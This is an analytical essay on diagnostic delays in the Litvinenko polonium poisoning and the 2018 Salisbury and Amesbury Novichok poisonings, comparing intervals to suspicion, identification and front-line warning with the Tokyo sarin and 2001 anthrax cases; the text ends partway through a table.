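| Group | Tested | Above reporting level | 1 mSv or more | 6 mSv or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and ambulance staff | 78 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Family, friends and visitors | 19 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Staff of one hotel bar | 16 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Customers of that bar | 256 | 38 | 17 | 6 |
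| Everyone categorised | 752 | 139 | 53 | 17 |

The highest dose was about 100 mSv, five times the annual limit for workers. Harrison and colleagues count eight people above 10 mSv, most of them staff at one hotel. These figures exclude the two contaminated people whom doctors examined in Russia, at least one of whom had a far higher dose.

Ordinary hygiene seems to have protected the health workers quite well. In a study of 37 of them, eight had tested positive, at levels too low to threaten their health (Medical Xpress, 2011). Bailey and colleagues calculated that a carer would have to take in at least several millilitres of Litvinenko's body fluids to reach the annual limit. The health workers were in less danger than the hospital staff in Tokyo had been from sarin vapour. An earlier diagnosis would have let staff take more care but would probably have prevented little harm.

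The bar's staff had no reason to think they were handling anything dangerous, and 13 of the 16 tested had taken in polonium. If Barnet had sent urine to Aldermaston on 15 November, officials could have closed the bar about a week sooner. The benefit is uncertain, because nobody can separate what the staff took in on 1 November from what they took in over the following three weeks.

Because of the delay, officials also lost evidence of exposure. They began measuring contamination on surfaces weeks after the poisoning, and by then people had cleaned many of those surfaces. A lawyer for the police told the Inquiry that the risk to the general public will never be known, according to The Irish Times' *Litvinenko inquiry hears evidence ‘condemns’ two*.

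By 13 December officials had checked 26 places and found polonium at about twelve. Watson gives a final total of more than 40, including hotels, restaurants and aircraft. He also cites a source who said that officials found traces on the London Underground and kept this secret to avoid panic. Many of the people at risk had left the country. The agency identified 664 people from 52 countries and territories who might have been exposed, but received urine results for only 176. In Britain, a health helpline took 3,806 calls about radiation poisoning between 25 November and 18 December, and the agency selected only 27 of these callers for further assessment.

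The police benefited most clearly from the identification. It gave them a radioactive trail to follow and led to murder charges against two men. Watson judges that if Litvinenko had died a week earlier, his death would have been recorded as unexplained.

### The intervals

The first two intervals start with the ambulance crew's visit in the early hours of 3 November. Physicists had understood alpha particles for about a century, so the third interval starts on the day that knowledge would first have helped the doctors.

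| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to suspicion | First ambulance crew, 3 November | Barnet's doctors consider radiation, 13 to 15 November | 10 to 12 days |
| Time to identification | First ambulance crew, 3 November | Aldermaston confirms polonium-210, 23 November | About 20 days (19 to the first, doubted reading) |
| Time to front line: where to get a more sensitive test for radiation | Negative Geiger test, 15 November | Guy's refers UCH to Aldermaston, 21 November | 6 days |
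| Time to front line: the probable name of the poison | First reading, night of 21 to 22 November | UCH's doctors hear of it, evening of 22 November | Less than a day |
| Time to front line: advice to the public | Aldermaston tells the police, 23 November | Health Protection Agency issues advice, 25 November | 2 days |

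## The Skripal poisoning in Salisbury, March 2018

Litvinenko told his doctors who he was, and at first they gave it little weight. Sergei Skripal was too ill to tell anyone, but within hours of his collapse the police and an intensive care consultant knew he had been a Russian intelligence officer. His doctors still took about a day to suspect a nerve agent, and in that time police officers entered his house and came into contact with the agent.

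### Two people on a bench

Skripal and his daughter Yulia sat down on a bench in the centre of Salisbury at about 3:45 p.m. on Sunday 4 March and became seriously unwell. Hughes records that the passers-by who helped them included two off-duty medical professionals. Helen Ord was an intensive care consultant for children, and Alison McCourt, an experienced emergency nurse, was the British Army's chief nursing officer.

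Yulia was half rigid, unresponsive and barely breathing. She had vomited and lost control of her bowels, and she was having seizures. Her father was chanting incomprehensibly and vomiting. Ord pushed Yulia's jaw forward to open her airway, and paramedics then fitted an airway device, which no ambulance crew in Tokyo had been able to do.

The paramedics thought an opioid overdose was the most likely cause, partly because of the pinpoint pupils. Many people in Salisbury were misusing opioids at the time, and overdoses were not unusual in that part of the city. Yulia's seizures and loss of bowel control fit a nerve agent better, but an overdose can also cause seizures by depriving the brain of oxygen. The crews were trying to keep two people alive and could leave a precise diagnosis until later.

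### The wrong injection

One of the paramedics, Lisa Wood, injected Sergei with naloxone, but it had no detectable effect. This was only weak evidence that he had not taken opioids, because patients who have taken them do not always respond to naloxone.

In the ambulance a second paramedic, Karl Bulpitt, meant to give Sergei another dose. Sergei vomited again, and in the rush to clear his airway somebody knocked over a bag and the vials got mixed up. Bulpitt injected atropine by mistake. Atropine is a standard treatment for nerve agent poisoning, but apparently nobody had suspected a nerve agent yet. Hughes concludes that the injection cannot have harmed Sergei and may have helped him.

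The mistaken dose of atropine could also have made Sergei's diagnosis harder. Atropine dries up saliva and fluid in the airways and speeds up a slow heart, so it can remove some of the signs that distinguish nerve agent poisoning from an opioid overdose. Anyone who thought he had received two doses of naloxone would also have misjudged his response to it. But the mix-up cannot explain much of the delay, because the hospital first diagnosed Yulia with an overdose too. She had the same illness, and nothing suggests that she received atropine by mistake.

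### What the internet searches changed

The police found Sergei's driving licence in his wallet, and Yulia was carrying a Russian mobile phone. His name was not in Wiltshire Police's records. Detective Sergeant Nick Bailey gave evidence that one of his team then typed the name into Google and found a newspaper article about a spy whom Russia had released in an exchange (BBC, 2024).

Officers had noticed open windows at Sergei's house, and the police had discussed having a neighbour with a key go in with an officer to check the house and shut them. After Bailey's team read the article, they tried to stop the visit. Hughes later concluded that the attackers had put the Novichok on the front door handle, so finding the article may have saved the neighbour from serious poisoning.

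Stephen Cockroft, the consultant treating the Skripals, also looked up the name. He told the inquiry that a police constable had advised him to do it, according to the BBC's *Doctor 'gobsmacked' when spy's daughter woke up*.

The article suggested that somebody might have attacked Sergei, but not what they had used. Cockroft considered carfentanil, an extremely potent synthetic opioid. He had been interested in such drugs since the early 1990s, including Russia's suspected use of them, and he thought anyone who used carfentanil on a person could only intend to kill. It would account for the pupils, the coma and perhaps the failure of naloxone. So at first the news about Sergei's past was consistent with the opioid diagnosis. When a lawyer asked Cockroft whether he would have considered a nerve agent that night, he called it "a pretty wild thing to suddenly think of".

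The official sources on Sergei's background were less useful than the newspaper. In a statement reported in the BBC's coverage of the hearings, the inspector running the police control room said she had rung Special Branch, the local counter-terrorism intelligence unit (Grimshaw, Tunnidge and colleagues, 2024). She said the chief inspector there told her that no former Russian spy lived in the area, and acted as though her colleagues were overreacting. Hughes found that Counter Terrorism Policing did have information that Sergei might be a retired Russian military intelligence officer, but that nobody reported it to the superintendent on call. The police had already learned this from the internet by then, but Ben Mant, the detective inspector in charge overnight, took "great comfort" from hearing that Special Branch had nothing to share and was not expressing an interest.

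### Seven signs out of twelve

The control room inspector also wanted advice from someone trained in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) incidents. As Grimshaw and colleagues report, she left a voicemail for an on-call adviser from a neighbouring force, who never rang back. One of Wiltshire's own advisers was off duty and another was on holiday. She then reached a third, whom the inquiry called VN005 to protect his identity.

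Colleagues first asked VN005 about fentanyl. By that evening he thought a CBRN attack was possible and that the poison was quite likely an organophosphate, though he also considered radiation. He told Mant that the Skripals had seven of the 12 symptoms of nerve agent poisoning.

This is the first time in Hughes's account that anyone suspected the right class of agent. Seven out of 12 is less conclusive than it may sound, because the list overlaps with the signs of opioid poisoning. But anyone working through such a list has to look beyond the pupils and breathing, which had suggested an overdose.

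Tim Corner, the superintendent on call, told the duty officer at the National CBRN Centre that the cause might be radiation or a nerve agent. She said she would speak to scientists and call him back. Scientists then called him many times and told him that the symptoms did not sound like radiation poisoning. According to his statement, nobody mentioned a chemical agent again.

Corner had asked about two possible causes and received an answer about one. It is unclear whether the scientists heard the second half of his question. If they did, they could have told him which signs to look for, or suggested that the hospital order a cholinesterase test. Hughes points out that the calls gave Corner no reassurance about nerve agents, but hearing a series of experts rule out one frightening explanation may still have made the situation seem less dangerous.

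### The doctors change their minds

Mant and Bailey went to the hospital and spoke to Cockroft. Police and doctors agreed in the early hours of Monday that radiation was unlikely, and they discussed attempted murder and suicide. It is unclear whether anyone passed on VN005's count of symptoms. If someone did, it does not seem to have persuaded Cockroft.

James Haslam, another intensive care consultant, took over the Skripals' care. He thought their symptoms were too extreme for an ordinary recreational drug overdose. On Monday they still had low blood pressure, very low body temperatures and no reflexes. A deep opioid coma can look similar, but an overdose should normally have begun to wear off by then. These signs and Sergei's history led the doctors to consider organophosphates as well as opioids.

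Haslam told the inquiry that by Monday evening he had begun to wonder about organophosphates. He had never treated a case of organophosphate poisoning, but he remembered the chemicals from studying for exams. He asked how to test for them and spent most of that night reading about them. The knowledge he needed was public and already familiar to him, but he thought of it only after watching the patients for about a day.

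Ishimatsu had needed only about two hours in Tokyo, helped by his experience of pesticide poisoning and by seeing many patients with the same signs. Haslam had only two patients, who had collapsed in a place where drugs were the usual explanation for a collapse.

At about 4 a.m. on Tuesday 6 March, tests showed that the Skripals' acetylcholinesterase was inhibited, which strongly suggested an organophosphate or a similar substance. If the doctors requested these tests on Monday evening, the results took roughly ten hours.

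The test could have been requested earlier. Bailey had collected two vials of blood and two of urine from the intensive care unit in the early hours of Monday so they could be checked for a cause. It is unclear whether the laboratory used these samples or others. If VN005's suspicion had led to a test late on Sunday evening, and the test had taken the same time, Haslam would have had the result on Monday morning, almost a day sooner, but still too late for the officers who entered the house.

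### What Porton Down added

The hospital also had somebody with CBRN training, Paul Russell, a consultant in microbiology and virology. His colleagues consulted him on Monday, after a possible CBRN incident was declared. He advised them on protective clothing and spoke to the defence laboratory at Porton Down.

The sources describe Russell's role differently. The Law Society of Ireland's *Salisbury poisoning medic tells how hospital dealt with nerve agent* (2020), a report of a talk he gave in Dublin, calls him the medic who took charge and reports his fear of prosecution for corporate manslaughter. Hughes writes that Russell was not directly responsible for managing either patient. Perhaps he led part of the hospital's wider response and left the treatment to the intensive care consultants.

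Those consultants had already been providing the most urgent treatment, life support, for many hours. Neither patient could breathe unaided on arrival, and several of their organs were failing. Haslam told the inquiry that both would have died without it. As in Tokyo, this care did not have to wait for a diagnosis, and the Skripals had already survived for about a day when Haslam began to suspect an organophosphate. This complicates the view in *Novichok agents* that they survived because of their clinicians' diagnostic skill.

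The diagnosis allowed more specific treatment. The doctors gave atropine, pralidoxime and hyoscine, which blocks the same receptors as atropine. All three can be used against nerve agents in general, so the doctors could give them without knowing that this one was a Novichok. Hughes does not give the time of the first deliberate dose. An earlier dose might have helped, but if Novichoks do block the enzyme irreversibly, a day's delay in giving pralidoxime may have harmed the patients less than it would have with another agent.

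Further tests by the laboratory identified the specific Novichok. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sent a team to Salisbury from 19 to 23 March, and laboratories abroad confirmed the result. Knowing the exact agent helped the investigators, who had to test every place the Skripals had been. It probably made less difference to the Skripals' treatment than the cholinesterase result, although the doctors worked closely with Porton Down's experts, whose support Hughes describes as considerable.

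Those experts did not know everything either. In Forces News' *Continual learning curve three years after novichok poisonings*, one of them, Professor Atkins, said that Novichok's existence was already public, but that the staff "had to learn a great deal". Britain had no previous known case of Novichok poisoning. The doctors' expectations for Yulia show how little information anyone had to guide them. On 8 March, four days after her collapse, Cockroft, who had not expected to see her move again, found her awake and trying to get out of bed while attached to a ventilator. She left hospital on 9 April, and her father left on 16 May.

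Knowledge gained at the hospital was slow to reach other doctors. In a review published online 15 months after the attack, Hulse, Haslam and colleagues (2019) wrote that they were still looking forward to clinical publications from the Salisbury staff. Haslam, Russell and colleagues (2022) later published lessons from Salisbury and the June poisonings in nearby Amesbury, but concentrated on how the hospital and local organisations had responded.

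### Inside and outside the house

At about 2 a.m. on Monday the police decided to enter Sergei's house. They worried that somebody might be lying ill inside, and that there might be a dangerous substance or evidence of what had happened. Corner had also considered the possibility of a suicide pact. VN005 had earlier advised against a search until the hospital knew more, but he now advised that the available protective equipment was suitable. He went in with Bailey and another officer.

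They wore protective suits, goggles, masks, gloves and overshoes. Bailey opened the front door with the neighbour's key. His goggles steamed up, and Hughes thinks he most likely pushed them up with a glove that had touched the door. This is not certain, because Bailey no longer remembers entering the house and relied on his earlier statements. He told the inquiry that he did not think anyone had trained him to put on and take off the equipment.

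Constable Oliver Bell stood guard outside. He lent the others his torch and body camera and took them back when they came out. About 15 minutes after they left, one of his eyes began to hurt and twitch, and its pupil shrank to a pinpoint and stopped reacting. The hospital decontaminated him that night, and he had to return for tests on five later days. VN005 lost all feeling in one finger for several days. McCourt and her daughter, who had been at the bench, also suffered physical and psychological effects.

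Bell's eye was an important clue. Opioids shrink both pupils by acting on the brain, whereas a nerve agent that touches one eye can shrink that pupil alone. Bell was an alert police officer with no reason to have taken opioids, and he had developed one painful pinpoint pupil outside the patients' house. The hospital took this seriously enough to decontaminate him, but Hughes does not mention it among the reasons the Skripals' doctors changed their minds. If somebody had recognised what it meant, the doctors might have suspected a nerve agent before dawn on Monday.

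Bailey also had a warning sign. Back at the police station, he felt sweaty and saw in the bathroom that his pupils were "little pin pricks", which he put down to tiredness and stress. He got home at 6:45 a.m., woke around midday covered in sweat and went to the hospital, where he explained what he had been doing. A nurse checked his blood pressure, temperature and heart rate. According to the BBC, he then got "the all clear" and went home with instructions to watch his symptoms.

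His condition worsened that night. At about 5 a.m. on Tuesday he went downstairs and turned on the lights, and everything he saw was juddering. The hospital admitted him later that day, and he spent about 16 days in intensive care. He has largely recovered physically, but Hughes found that he still has some after-effects.

Sending Bailey home seems to be the clearest case in Salisbury of harm from a lack of agent-specific knowledge, although nobody can say how much harm it did. He had been inside the house, and the same hospital had decontaminated Bell hours earlier. The nurse's three checks can all be normal in a mild case. Asking about his eyes might have led to a cholinesterase test and earlier treatment. His answer would at least have been a reason to keep him in hospital and wash off anything still on his skin.

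The hospital's staff seem to have escaped serious poisoning, even though they treated the Skripals on Sunday before Russell could advise them on protective clothing. Haslam and colleagues count three critically ill patients besides the Skripals across the two incidents: Bailey and the two people poisoned in June.

### Would a stronger warning have protected the officers?

Hughes has good reason to doubt that more emphasis on VN005's concerns would have led to greater precautions. The police already knew about Sergei's past and were treating this as a possible CBRN incident. An officer with the relevant training had approved their equipment. And someone might have been dying in the house, which would have been a reason to go in whatever the poison was.

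This argument is persuasive about the decision to enter, but less so about what happened afterwards. An officer who expected a nerve agent could have sealed the torch and camera in a bag instead of handing them back to Bell, which might have spared Bell. Somebody could also have told everyone involved to go to hospital if their pupils shrank. Both precautions would have taken little effort, like bagging patients' clothes in Tokyo.

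Bailey's contamination was harder to prevent. Nobody knew that the poison was on the door handle, and steamed-up goggles are a problem with any agent. Hughes treats the officers' injuries as evidence of how dangerous slight contact with Novichok can be, even for people who use protective equipment well. A clearer warning would probably have helped Bailey more on Monday afternoon, when he was at the hospital with symptoms, than at the front door.

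### The intervals

The start times are approximate because the paramedics reached the bench sometime between the Skripals' collapse at about 3:45 p.m. and their departure for hospital at about 5 p.m. A police officer suspected the right class of agent before the doctors did, so the table gives the doctors' time to suspicion separately.

| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to suspicion: police | Paramedics treat the Skripals, afternoon of 4 March | VN005 suspects an organophosphate, that evening | A few hours |
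| Time to suspicion: hospital doctors | Paramedics treat the Skripals, afternoon of 4 March | Haslam suspects an organophosphate, by the evening of 5 March | About a day |
| Time to identification | Paramedics treat the Skripals, afternoon of 4 March | Cholinesterase result, about 4 a.m. on 6 March | About 36 hours |
| Time to front line: VN005's suspicion | VN005 suspects an organophosphate, evening of 4 March | He tells Mant, before the police enter the house at about 2:20 a.m. on 5 March | A few hours |
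| Time to front line: Porton Down's expertise | The Skripals reach hospital, after 5 p.m. on 4 March | Russell speaks to the laboratory, 5 March | About a day at most |

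## The second Novichok poisoning, in Amesbury, June 2018

On 30 June 2018 Dawn Sturgess and her partner, Charlie Rowley, fell ill at his flat in Amesbury, about seven miles from Salisbury. Rowley had given her what he thought was a bottle of perfume, but it contained Novichok that the Skripals' attackers had left behind. The local ambulance service, police force and hospital had all dealt with the Skripals less than four months earlier, so inexperience explains much less here than it did in March. The paramedics who treated Rowley soon suspected a nerve agent, but police officers and a hospital doctor told them the cause was drugs.

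### What responders received after March

In March, the first crews had mistaken nerve agent poisoning for an opioid overdose. Hughes argues that first responders then needed to know how easily they could confuse the two. A second attack was unlikely, but nerve agent still in Salisbury might poison someone else. Four documents reached at least some of the responders.

| Document | Who received it | Listed the signs of nerve agent poisoning? | Warned of confusion with opioid overdose? |
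|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet on the DuoDote, an injector containing atropine and pralidoxime | All local ambulance staff in 2017; Wiltshire's paramedics again in March 2018 | Yes | No |
| Public Health England's guidance for GPs and emergency departments | Its intended readers, and Wiltshire's paramedics in March | Yes | No |
| First note from the National CBRN Centre | Only CBRN advisers and commanders in the police, fire and ambulance services | Yes | No |
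| Second note from the National CBRN Centre | Meant for all first responders | No, only general signs of exposure to hazardous substances | No |

Paramedics received no explicit warning about the confusion until early July. Mark Faulkner, the inquiry's expert on paramedic care, did not criticise this and doubted how much extra documents help front-line staff. But one sentence telling crews to look for heavy sweating and streaming saliva would have been enough.

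Ordinary police officers received even less. The CBRN Centre restricted its list of signs because the attack was still sensitive when it wrote the note. Hughes accepts that reason for the first days, but finds that once the public knew about the attack, the advice could and should have gone to more people and should have mentioned the risk of confusion. The restriction achieved little by then, since every paramedic in the county already had a similar list. Grimshaw and colleagues report that Paul Mills, Wiltshire's deputy chief constable, told the inquiry his force should have asked the Centre for permission to share the note more widely.

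On 15 March an official at the Department of Health and Social Care wrote a paper on how more of the agent might turn up, and recommended passing the lessons of Salisbury rapidly to first responders. The covering email advised limited circulation. Wayne Darch, the ambulance service's head of emergency preparedness, never saw the paper, according to BBC News' *'Paramedics raised Novichok alarm but were overruled'*.

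### Two emergency calls from one flat

Rowley called 999 at 10:14 on the Saturday morning. He had found Sturgess in the bath with her clothes on, convulsing and foaming at the mouth. When the first paramedic arrived about nine minutes later, her heart had stopped. The crews gave her oxygen, adrenaline and, as a precaution, naloxone. They restarted her heart after at least about half an hour.

The ambulances carried DuoDote injectors, but BBC News reports that the crew thought a neurological problem had caused the cardiac arrest and saw no need to use them. Rowley told the paramedics that Sturgess did not take drugs (The Herald). This was true, but they could not easily check it, and a patient whose heart has stopped shows few of the signs that distinguish one poison from another.

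Rowley stayed in Amesbury. He went to the pharmacy for his daily methadone and then to a church fête with a friend, Sam Hobson. He became unwell after they got back to the flat at about 15:30, and Hobson called an ambulance at 18:42. Two Salisbury paramedics, Ben Channon and Lee Martin, arrived five minutes later and found Rowley leaning against the living-room wall. He was sweating, salivating heavily and making what Channon called "mooing" noises, and his muscles were unusually tense.

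The two paramedics first assumed their patient had taken an overdose, but his saliva and tense muscles did not fit that explanation. They knew about the Skripals, and that another ambulance had already gone to the same address that day. They put on protective clothing before treating him and asked their control room to alert the police, the fire brigade and a hazardous-area team. A third paramedic, Ian Parsons, who had attended the Skripals in March, had the same suspicion.

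The paramedics treated Rowley for both possibilities, with naloxone and atropine. He did not improve immediately, but he began to salivate less. Faulkner called their treatment exemplary and thought it might have been a key contribution to saving Rowley's life.

### Why the police view prevailed

The ambulance service told the police control room that Rowley's symptoms resembled those in Salisbury. The Herald reports that Inspector Andy Noble, who was managing the force's incidents that evening, still thought drugs were the most likely cause. The police had recent intelligence about Rowley and drugs, and some officers knew him and Hobson personally. Two officers who shared Noble's view, Inspector Marcus Beresford-Smith and Acting Sergeant Iain McKerlie, went to the flat. They crossed the cordon against Parsons's warning and searched the flat wearing gloves but no extensive protection. They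 found needles, which seemed to confirm that drugs were the cause.

Channon described "heated" conversations with the officers, according to BBC News' *'Salisbury poisoning at forefront of our minds'*. McKerlie told the inquiry that there had been "no obvious connection to Russia". Beresford-Smith, who scaled back the response, said he had not known that Parsons had attended the Skripals. The police intelligence was accurate, since Rowley did inject opioids and had probably used drugs in the flat the night before, but it did not explain why he was salivating so much.

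Meanwhile, Detective Sergeant Kerry Lawes had gone to the hospital to ask how doctors were treating Sturgess. Stephen Jukes, her intensive care consultant, thought opioids were the most likely cause. But he had helped treat the Skripals, and he was slightly worried that the same thing was happening again or that somebody had contaminated the drugs with an organophosphate. Lawes told him what the police knew about Rowley, and Hughes thinks this must have made Jukes more inclined to suspect opioids. Lawes then told McKerlie that the hospital was treating Sturgess for a probable overdose.

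The medical opinion the police received repeated information they had supplied themselves. The officers at the flat had not told Lawes what the paramedics suspected, so she could not ask Jukes about it. Much the same had happened with the thallium diagnosis in Litvinenko's case.

The hospital's CBRN expert, Paul Russell, who had advised on protective clothing in March, also accepted the drugs explanation. He had heard from a colleague that the hospital and the police knew both patients for substance and alcohol misuse. He knew the paramedics suspected an organophosphate, but he did not ask them why, or what they had given Rowley, so he did not know about the atropine, which might have reduced the signs he would have looked for. Channon testified that Russell told him it was "categorically drugs" and advised him to take off his protective equipment (BBC News), but Channon refused.

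Hughes concludes that the error at the flat was not mainly due to ignorance of the overlapping symptoms. The paramedics had read the signs correctly and told the police, but the officers gave priority to their own assessment. Under national guidelines, the emergency services were already supposed to share what they knew and reach a joint view of the risk. Mills defended the officers' hypothesis as reasonable but called them "overly confident", and said they should have asked the other services what they knew.

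This is convincing, because the officers did not need to recognise a nerve agent themselves when people who could were standing next to them. But the missing advice may have mattered a little more than this implies, since officers might have believed the paramedics more readily if their own force had already warned them about the same mistake. Hughes accepts that better information might have made the officers more open-minded.

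The error could have killed somebody, because the bottle stayed on the kitchen worktop, among glasses and other clutter beside the sink, until searchers found it on 11 July. Hughes writes that the consequences could have been catastrophic if the officers had touched it during their search. Some officers also described Sturgess as a known drug user, although there was no evidence that she took illegal drugs. The force later apologised.

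### One remaining test kit

Jukes acted on his slight worry that Saturday evening by asking an adviser at the defence laboratory whether the rapid cholinesterase tests from March were still available. The hospital had received two, and one was left. He used it on Sturgess's blood and found that something had inhibited the enzyme. Hughes's chronology does not give the date of this result. On Sunday Jukes arranged blood tests at a laboratory in Birmingham and told the police that organophosphates were a possibility. The police still suspected drugs, and on Monday they warned local drug users about a possible contaminated batch.

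The medical experts agreed that no treatment could have saved Sturgess by the time the first paramedic reached her, and her family came to accept this. She had stopped breathing before her heart stopped, so her brain was already short of oxygen when its blood supply failed. This injured her brain more than a sudden cardiac arrest would have. She died on 8 July.

Rowley's care was not significantly affected. Russell's failure to question the paramedics could have delayed Rowley's treatment, but by that evening other doctors were considering organophosphates, and the hospital soon treated him for possible organophosphate poisoning. Hughes finds that Rowley would probably have died without life support and prompt treatment for the blocked enzyme. Rowley left hospital on 20 July with some lasting ill effects.

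### The warning not to pick things up

Months earlier, officials had considered the possibility of a discarded container. On 9 March a Public Health England group noted that it was "moving towards" telling people not to pick up unidentified containers. Two days later Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer, gave narrower advice, telling people who had visited the pub or restaurant where the Skripals had been to wash their clothes and wipe their belongings.

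The health department's paper of 15 March listed three ways more of the agent might surface: another targeted attack, an animal finding it, or a person accidentally finding discarded agent. It did not estimate how likely any of them was. In an interview in June, before Sturgess fell ill, a department official said that planners had considered the possibility of "a discarded bottle". They had agreed to prepare hospitals for more patients but not to "stoke panic" with a public message, and had assumed that the assassin had acted "professionally".

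The public first received the advice on 4 July. Davies believed she was repeating what she had said in March, and the home secretary told Parliament the same. Hughes found that Davies was mistaken. He thinks officials probably considered issuing the warning and decided against it, and he criticises them for keeping no record of that decision.

Sturgess's family argued that the advice was simple and might have stopped Rowley from taking the bottle or Sturgess from accepting it. In the *Statement on behalf of Dawn Sturgess' family* (2025), issued by their solicitors, Birnberg Peirce, they repeat that officials should have given the advice after the Salisbury attack. They add that the inquiry found officials had not properly considered it, but Hughes did not go that far. The family were also concerned that he made no recommendations. In its *Statement regarding the Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report*,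 Counter Terrorism Policing replies in general terms that much of the work to improve its response is already complete.

Hughes defends the decision not to warn people against picking things up as reasonable at the time. A warning would have implied that a nerve agent might be anywhere, and frightened callers could have overwhelmed the police and medical services. The washing advice had already worried people, although officials had meant to reassure them by saying it applied to fewer than 500 people. It also seemed unlikely that trained assassins would leave something so lethal in a public place. If they had, it could have been anywhere they had been, including London and the railway line from Salisbury.

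The last point is a good argument against a national warning but a weaker one against a warning in Salisbury, where officials knew somebody had used the agent. The police had searched the hedges and scrub near Skripal's house for discarded material. They also had information that Public Health England lacked. Samples they took in early May at the suspects' London hotel showed that the suspects' room was contaminated. Hughes considers the secrecy justified, because the investigation was so sensitive and the information would not have shown where the bottle was. But the contamination was at least some reason to doubt that the attackers had been as careful as officials assumed.

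Hughes concludes that nobody can know whether a warning would have worked. Contractors emptied Salisbury's bins at least once a week, so he thinks Rowley probably found the bottle within a few days of 4 March. On the night of 11 March, police stopped Rowley at a cordon while he was searching bins for things to sell. A warning after the meeting on 9 March might therefore have come too late to stop him from picking up the bottle, though he or Sturgess might have remembered the warning on 30 June.

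Fear of alarming the public did not justify keeping the signs of poisoning from police officers. The March paper had recommended briefing first responders, even though its author wanted few people to read the paper itself.

### The intervals

The first paramedic reached Sturgess at about 10:23 on 30 June. The time to identification is an upper limit. It assumes that Jukes had his result by the time officials changed their public advice on 4 July.

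| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to suspicion: from the first patient | First paramedic reaches Sturgess, about 10:23 | Channon and Martin suspect a nerve agent, soon after 18:47 | About eight and a half hours |
| Time to suspicion: Rowley alone | Channon and Martin reach him, about 18:47 | They suspect a nerve agent | Apparently minutes |
| Time to identification | First paramedic reaches Sturgess, about 10:23 | Jukes's cholinesterase test, presumably by 4 July | Less than five days |
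| Time to front line: the paramedics' suspicion | Soon after 18:47 | Police at the flat hear it, that evening | A few hours at most |
| Time to front line: the risk of confusion with opioids | Test result shows the mistake in Salisbury, 6 March | Paramedics receive a written warning, early July | About four months |

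## What the cases have in common and where they differ

For each case, the second column of this table gives the piece of missing knowledge that would probably have changed the response most.

| Case | Missing knowledge | Kind | Who had it | Time to suspicion | Time to identification | Time to front line | Did the delay do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, 1995 | Patients' clothes give off sarin vapour | Management | Doctors and rescuers in Matsumoto | Up to 2 hours | 2½ hours | Half an hour or more for the name, almost 9 months for experience of treating sarin | Responders: yes. Patients: probably few |
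| First anthrax patients, 2001 | A sore like a spider bite can be anthrax | Recognition | Anyone with a textbook | 6 hours to 13 days | 2 to 16 days | Less than a day to 8 days | Patients: probably little. Public: perhaps, through a lost warning |
| Postal workers, 2001 | A taped letter can release enough spores to kill | Not yet known | Nobody, though Army scientists and postal staff had parts of it | About a day | About 3 days | 3 days to a year | Patients: probably two deaths |
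| Litvinenko, 2006 | A Geiger counter can miss polonium inside the body | Identification | Physicists | 10 to 12 days | About 20 days | 6 days | Patient: almost certainly not. Public: perhaps |
| Salisbury, 2018 | The signs fit a nerve agent as well as an overdose | Recognition | A police adviser, Porton Down | A few hours (police), a day (doctors) | About 36 hours | A few hours to a day | Responders: probably. Patients: unclear |
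| Amesbury, 2018 | Drugs alone did not explain Rowley's signs | Recognition | The paramedics treating him | 8½ hours from the first patient | Under 5 days | A few hours for the paramedics' view, 4 months for a written warning | Nobody, as far as anyone knows, but the public stayed at risk |

Choosing one item per case takes some judgement. In Amesbury, knowing that the perfume bottle contained a nerve agent would have saved Sturgess, but that was a situational fact that only the attackers knew. The Amesbury row instead describes what the police officers at the flat failed to take in.

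Longer delays did not always do more harm. Litvinenko's doctors took the longest to find the cause, but he would almost certainly have died anyway. A hospital suspected anthrax about a day after the first Brentwood worker sought care, yet two men died who would probably have survived with earlier antibiotics.

In the nerve agent cases, life support kept patients alive before anyone knew the cause. The delay in identifying the agent mainly hurt responders, who went on breathing vapour or handling contaminated equipment.

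### Four explanations for the delays

In the Brentwood case, the missing knowledge largely did not exist yet. Experts did not know how badly a taped letter would leak, and they thought a person had to inhale thousands of spores to fall ill. GAO reports that they later came to believe fewer could be enough. In the other five cases, the main missing item was already in a textbook or in somebody's memory. Those cases also involved gaps in existing knowledge, such as how anthrax looks in an infant, but these gaps explain only a little of the delay.

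Another possibility is that somebody had the knowledge and nobody asked them. The doctors who had treated sarin patients from Matsumoto had to call St. Luke's themselves. Okumura and colleagues later recommended that hospitals build an information network during routine work, before a disaster happens. This would help once a hospital has a question to ask. At 8:30 that morning, though, St. Luke's was expecting burns from an explosion and had no reason to call a hospital that knew about nerve agents.

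The clearest example of a question nobody asked comes from Barnet Hospital, where the doctors needed a physicist to tell them what their Geiger counter could miss. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) draws the same conclusion in *Lessons Learned from the Response to Radiation Emergencies (1945–2010)* (2012).

Most of the delays fit the same explanation, that the knowledge was available but nobody suspected the agent. It fits the skin anthrax cases, Litvinenko's first ten days in medical care, the Skripals' first day in hospital and Sturgess's first hours. Similarly, the IAEA found that diagnoses in radiation accidents were often late because doctors did not know the symptoms of exposure.

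Not knowing the symptoms is a different problem from not thinking of them, but a patient's notes look the same in both cases. A doctor who never learned about nerve agents and one who learned about them twenty years ago will probably both write "overdose". We can tell that James Haslam's delay was of the second kind only because he told the inquiry that he remembered organophosphates from his exams.

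Finally, somebody may offer the right answer and others may reject it. This happened in Amesbury, and in a milder form when Litvinenko's wife asked whether somebody had poisoned him. The IAEA describes a patient whose hands had received a high dose of radiation. He told the doctor at his annual medical examination that he might have been exposed, but the doctor missed the signs, and the correct diagnosis took another 14 days.

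Responders need some agent-specific knowledge of their own even when an expert is available, because they have to judge whether the expert's answer fits the patient. In four of the six cases, somebody in authority gave responders or the people at risk a wrong answer. The Tokyo fire department identified the agent as acetonitrile, a poisons unit pointed to thallium, CDC thought sealed letters were safe to handle, and a hospital specialist told a paramedic in Amesbury that the cause was drugs. Shinichi Ishimatsu rejected acetonitrile because of his experience with other poisonings, and the Amesbury paramedic had seen Rowley's signs for himself, but the Postal Service had nothing to check CDC's advice against.

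### Why responders miss rare agents

A short calculation with invented numbers shows why a competent doctor can know the signs of nerve agent poisoning and still not suspect it.

Suppose that one in a million patients who arrive unconscious and barely breathing has nerve agent poisoning. Suppose also that a particular patient's signs are 100 times more likely with a nerve agent than with the other possible causes. The odds that this patient has nerve agent poisoning are then the starting odds, about one to a million, multiplied by 100.

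| What the doctor knows about the patient | Starting odds | Odds after seeing the signs | Chance of nerve agent poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
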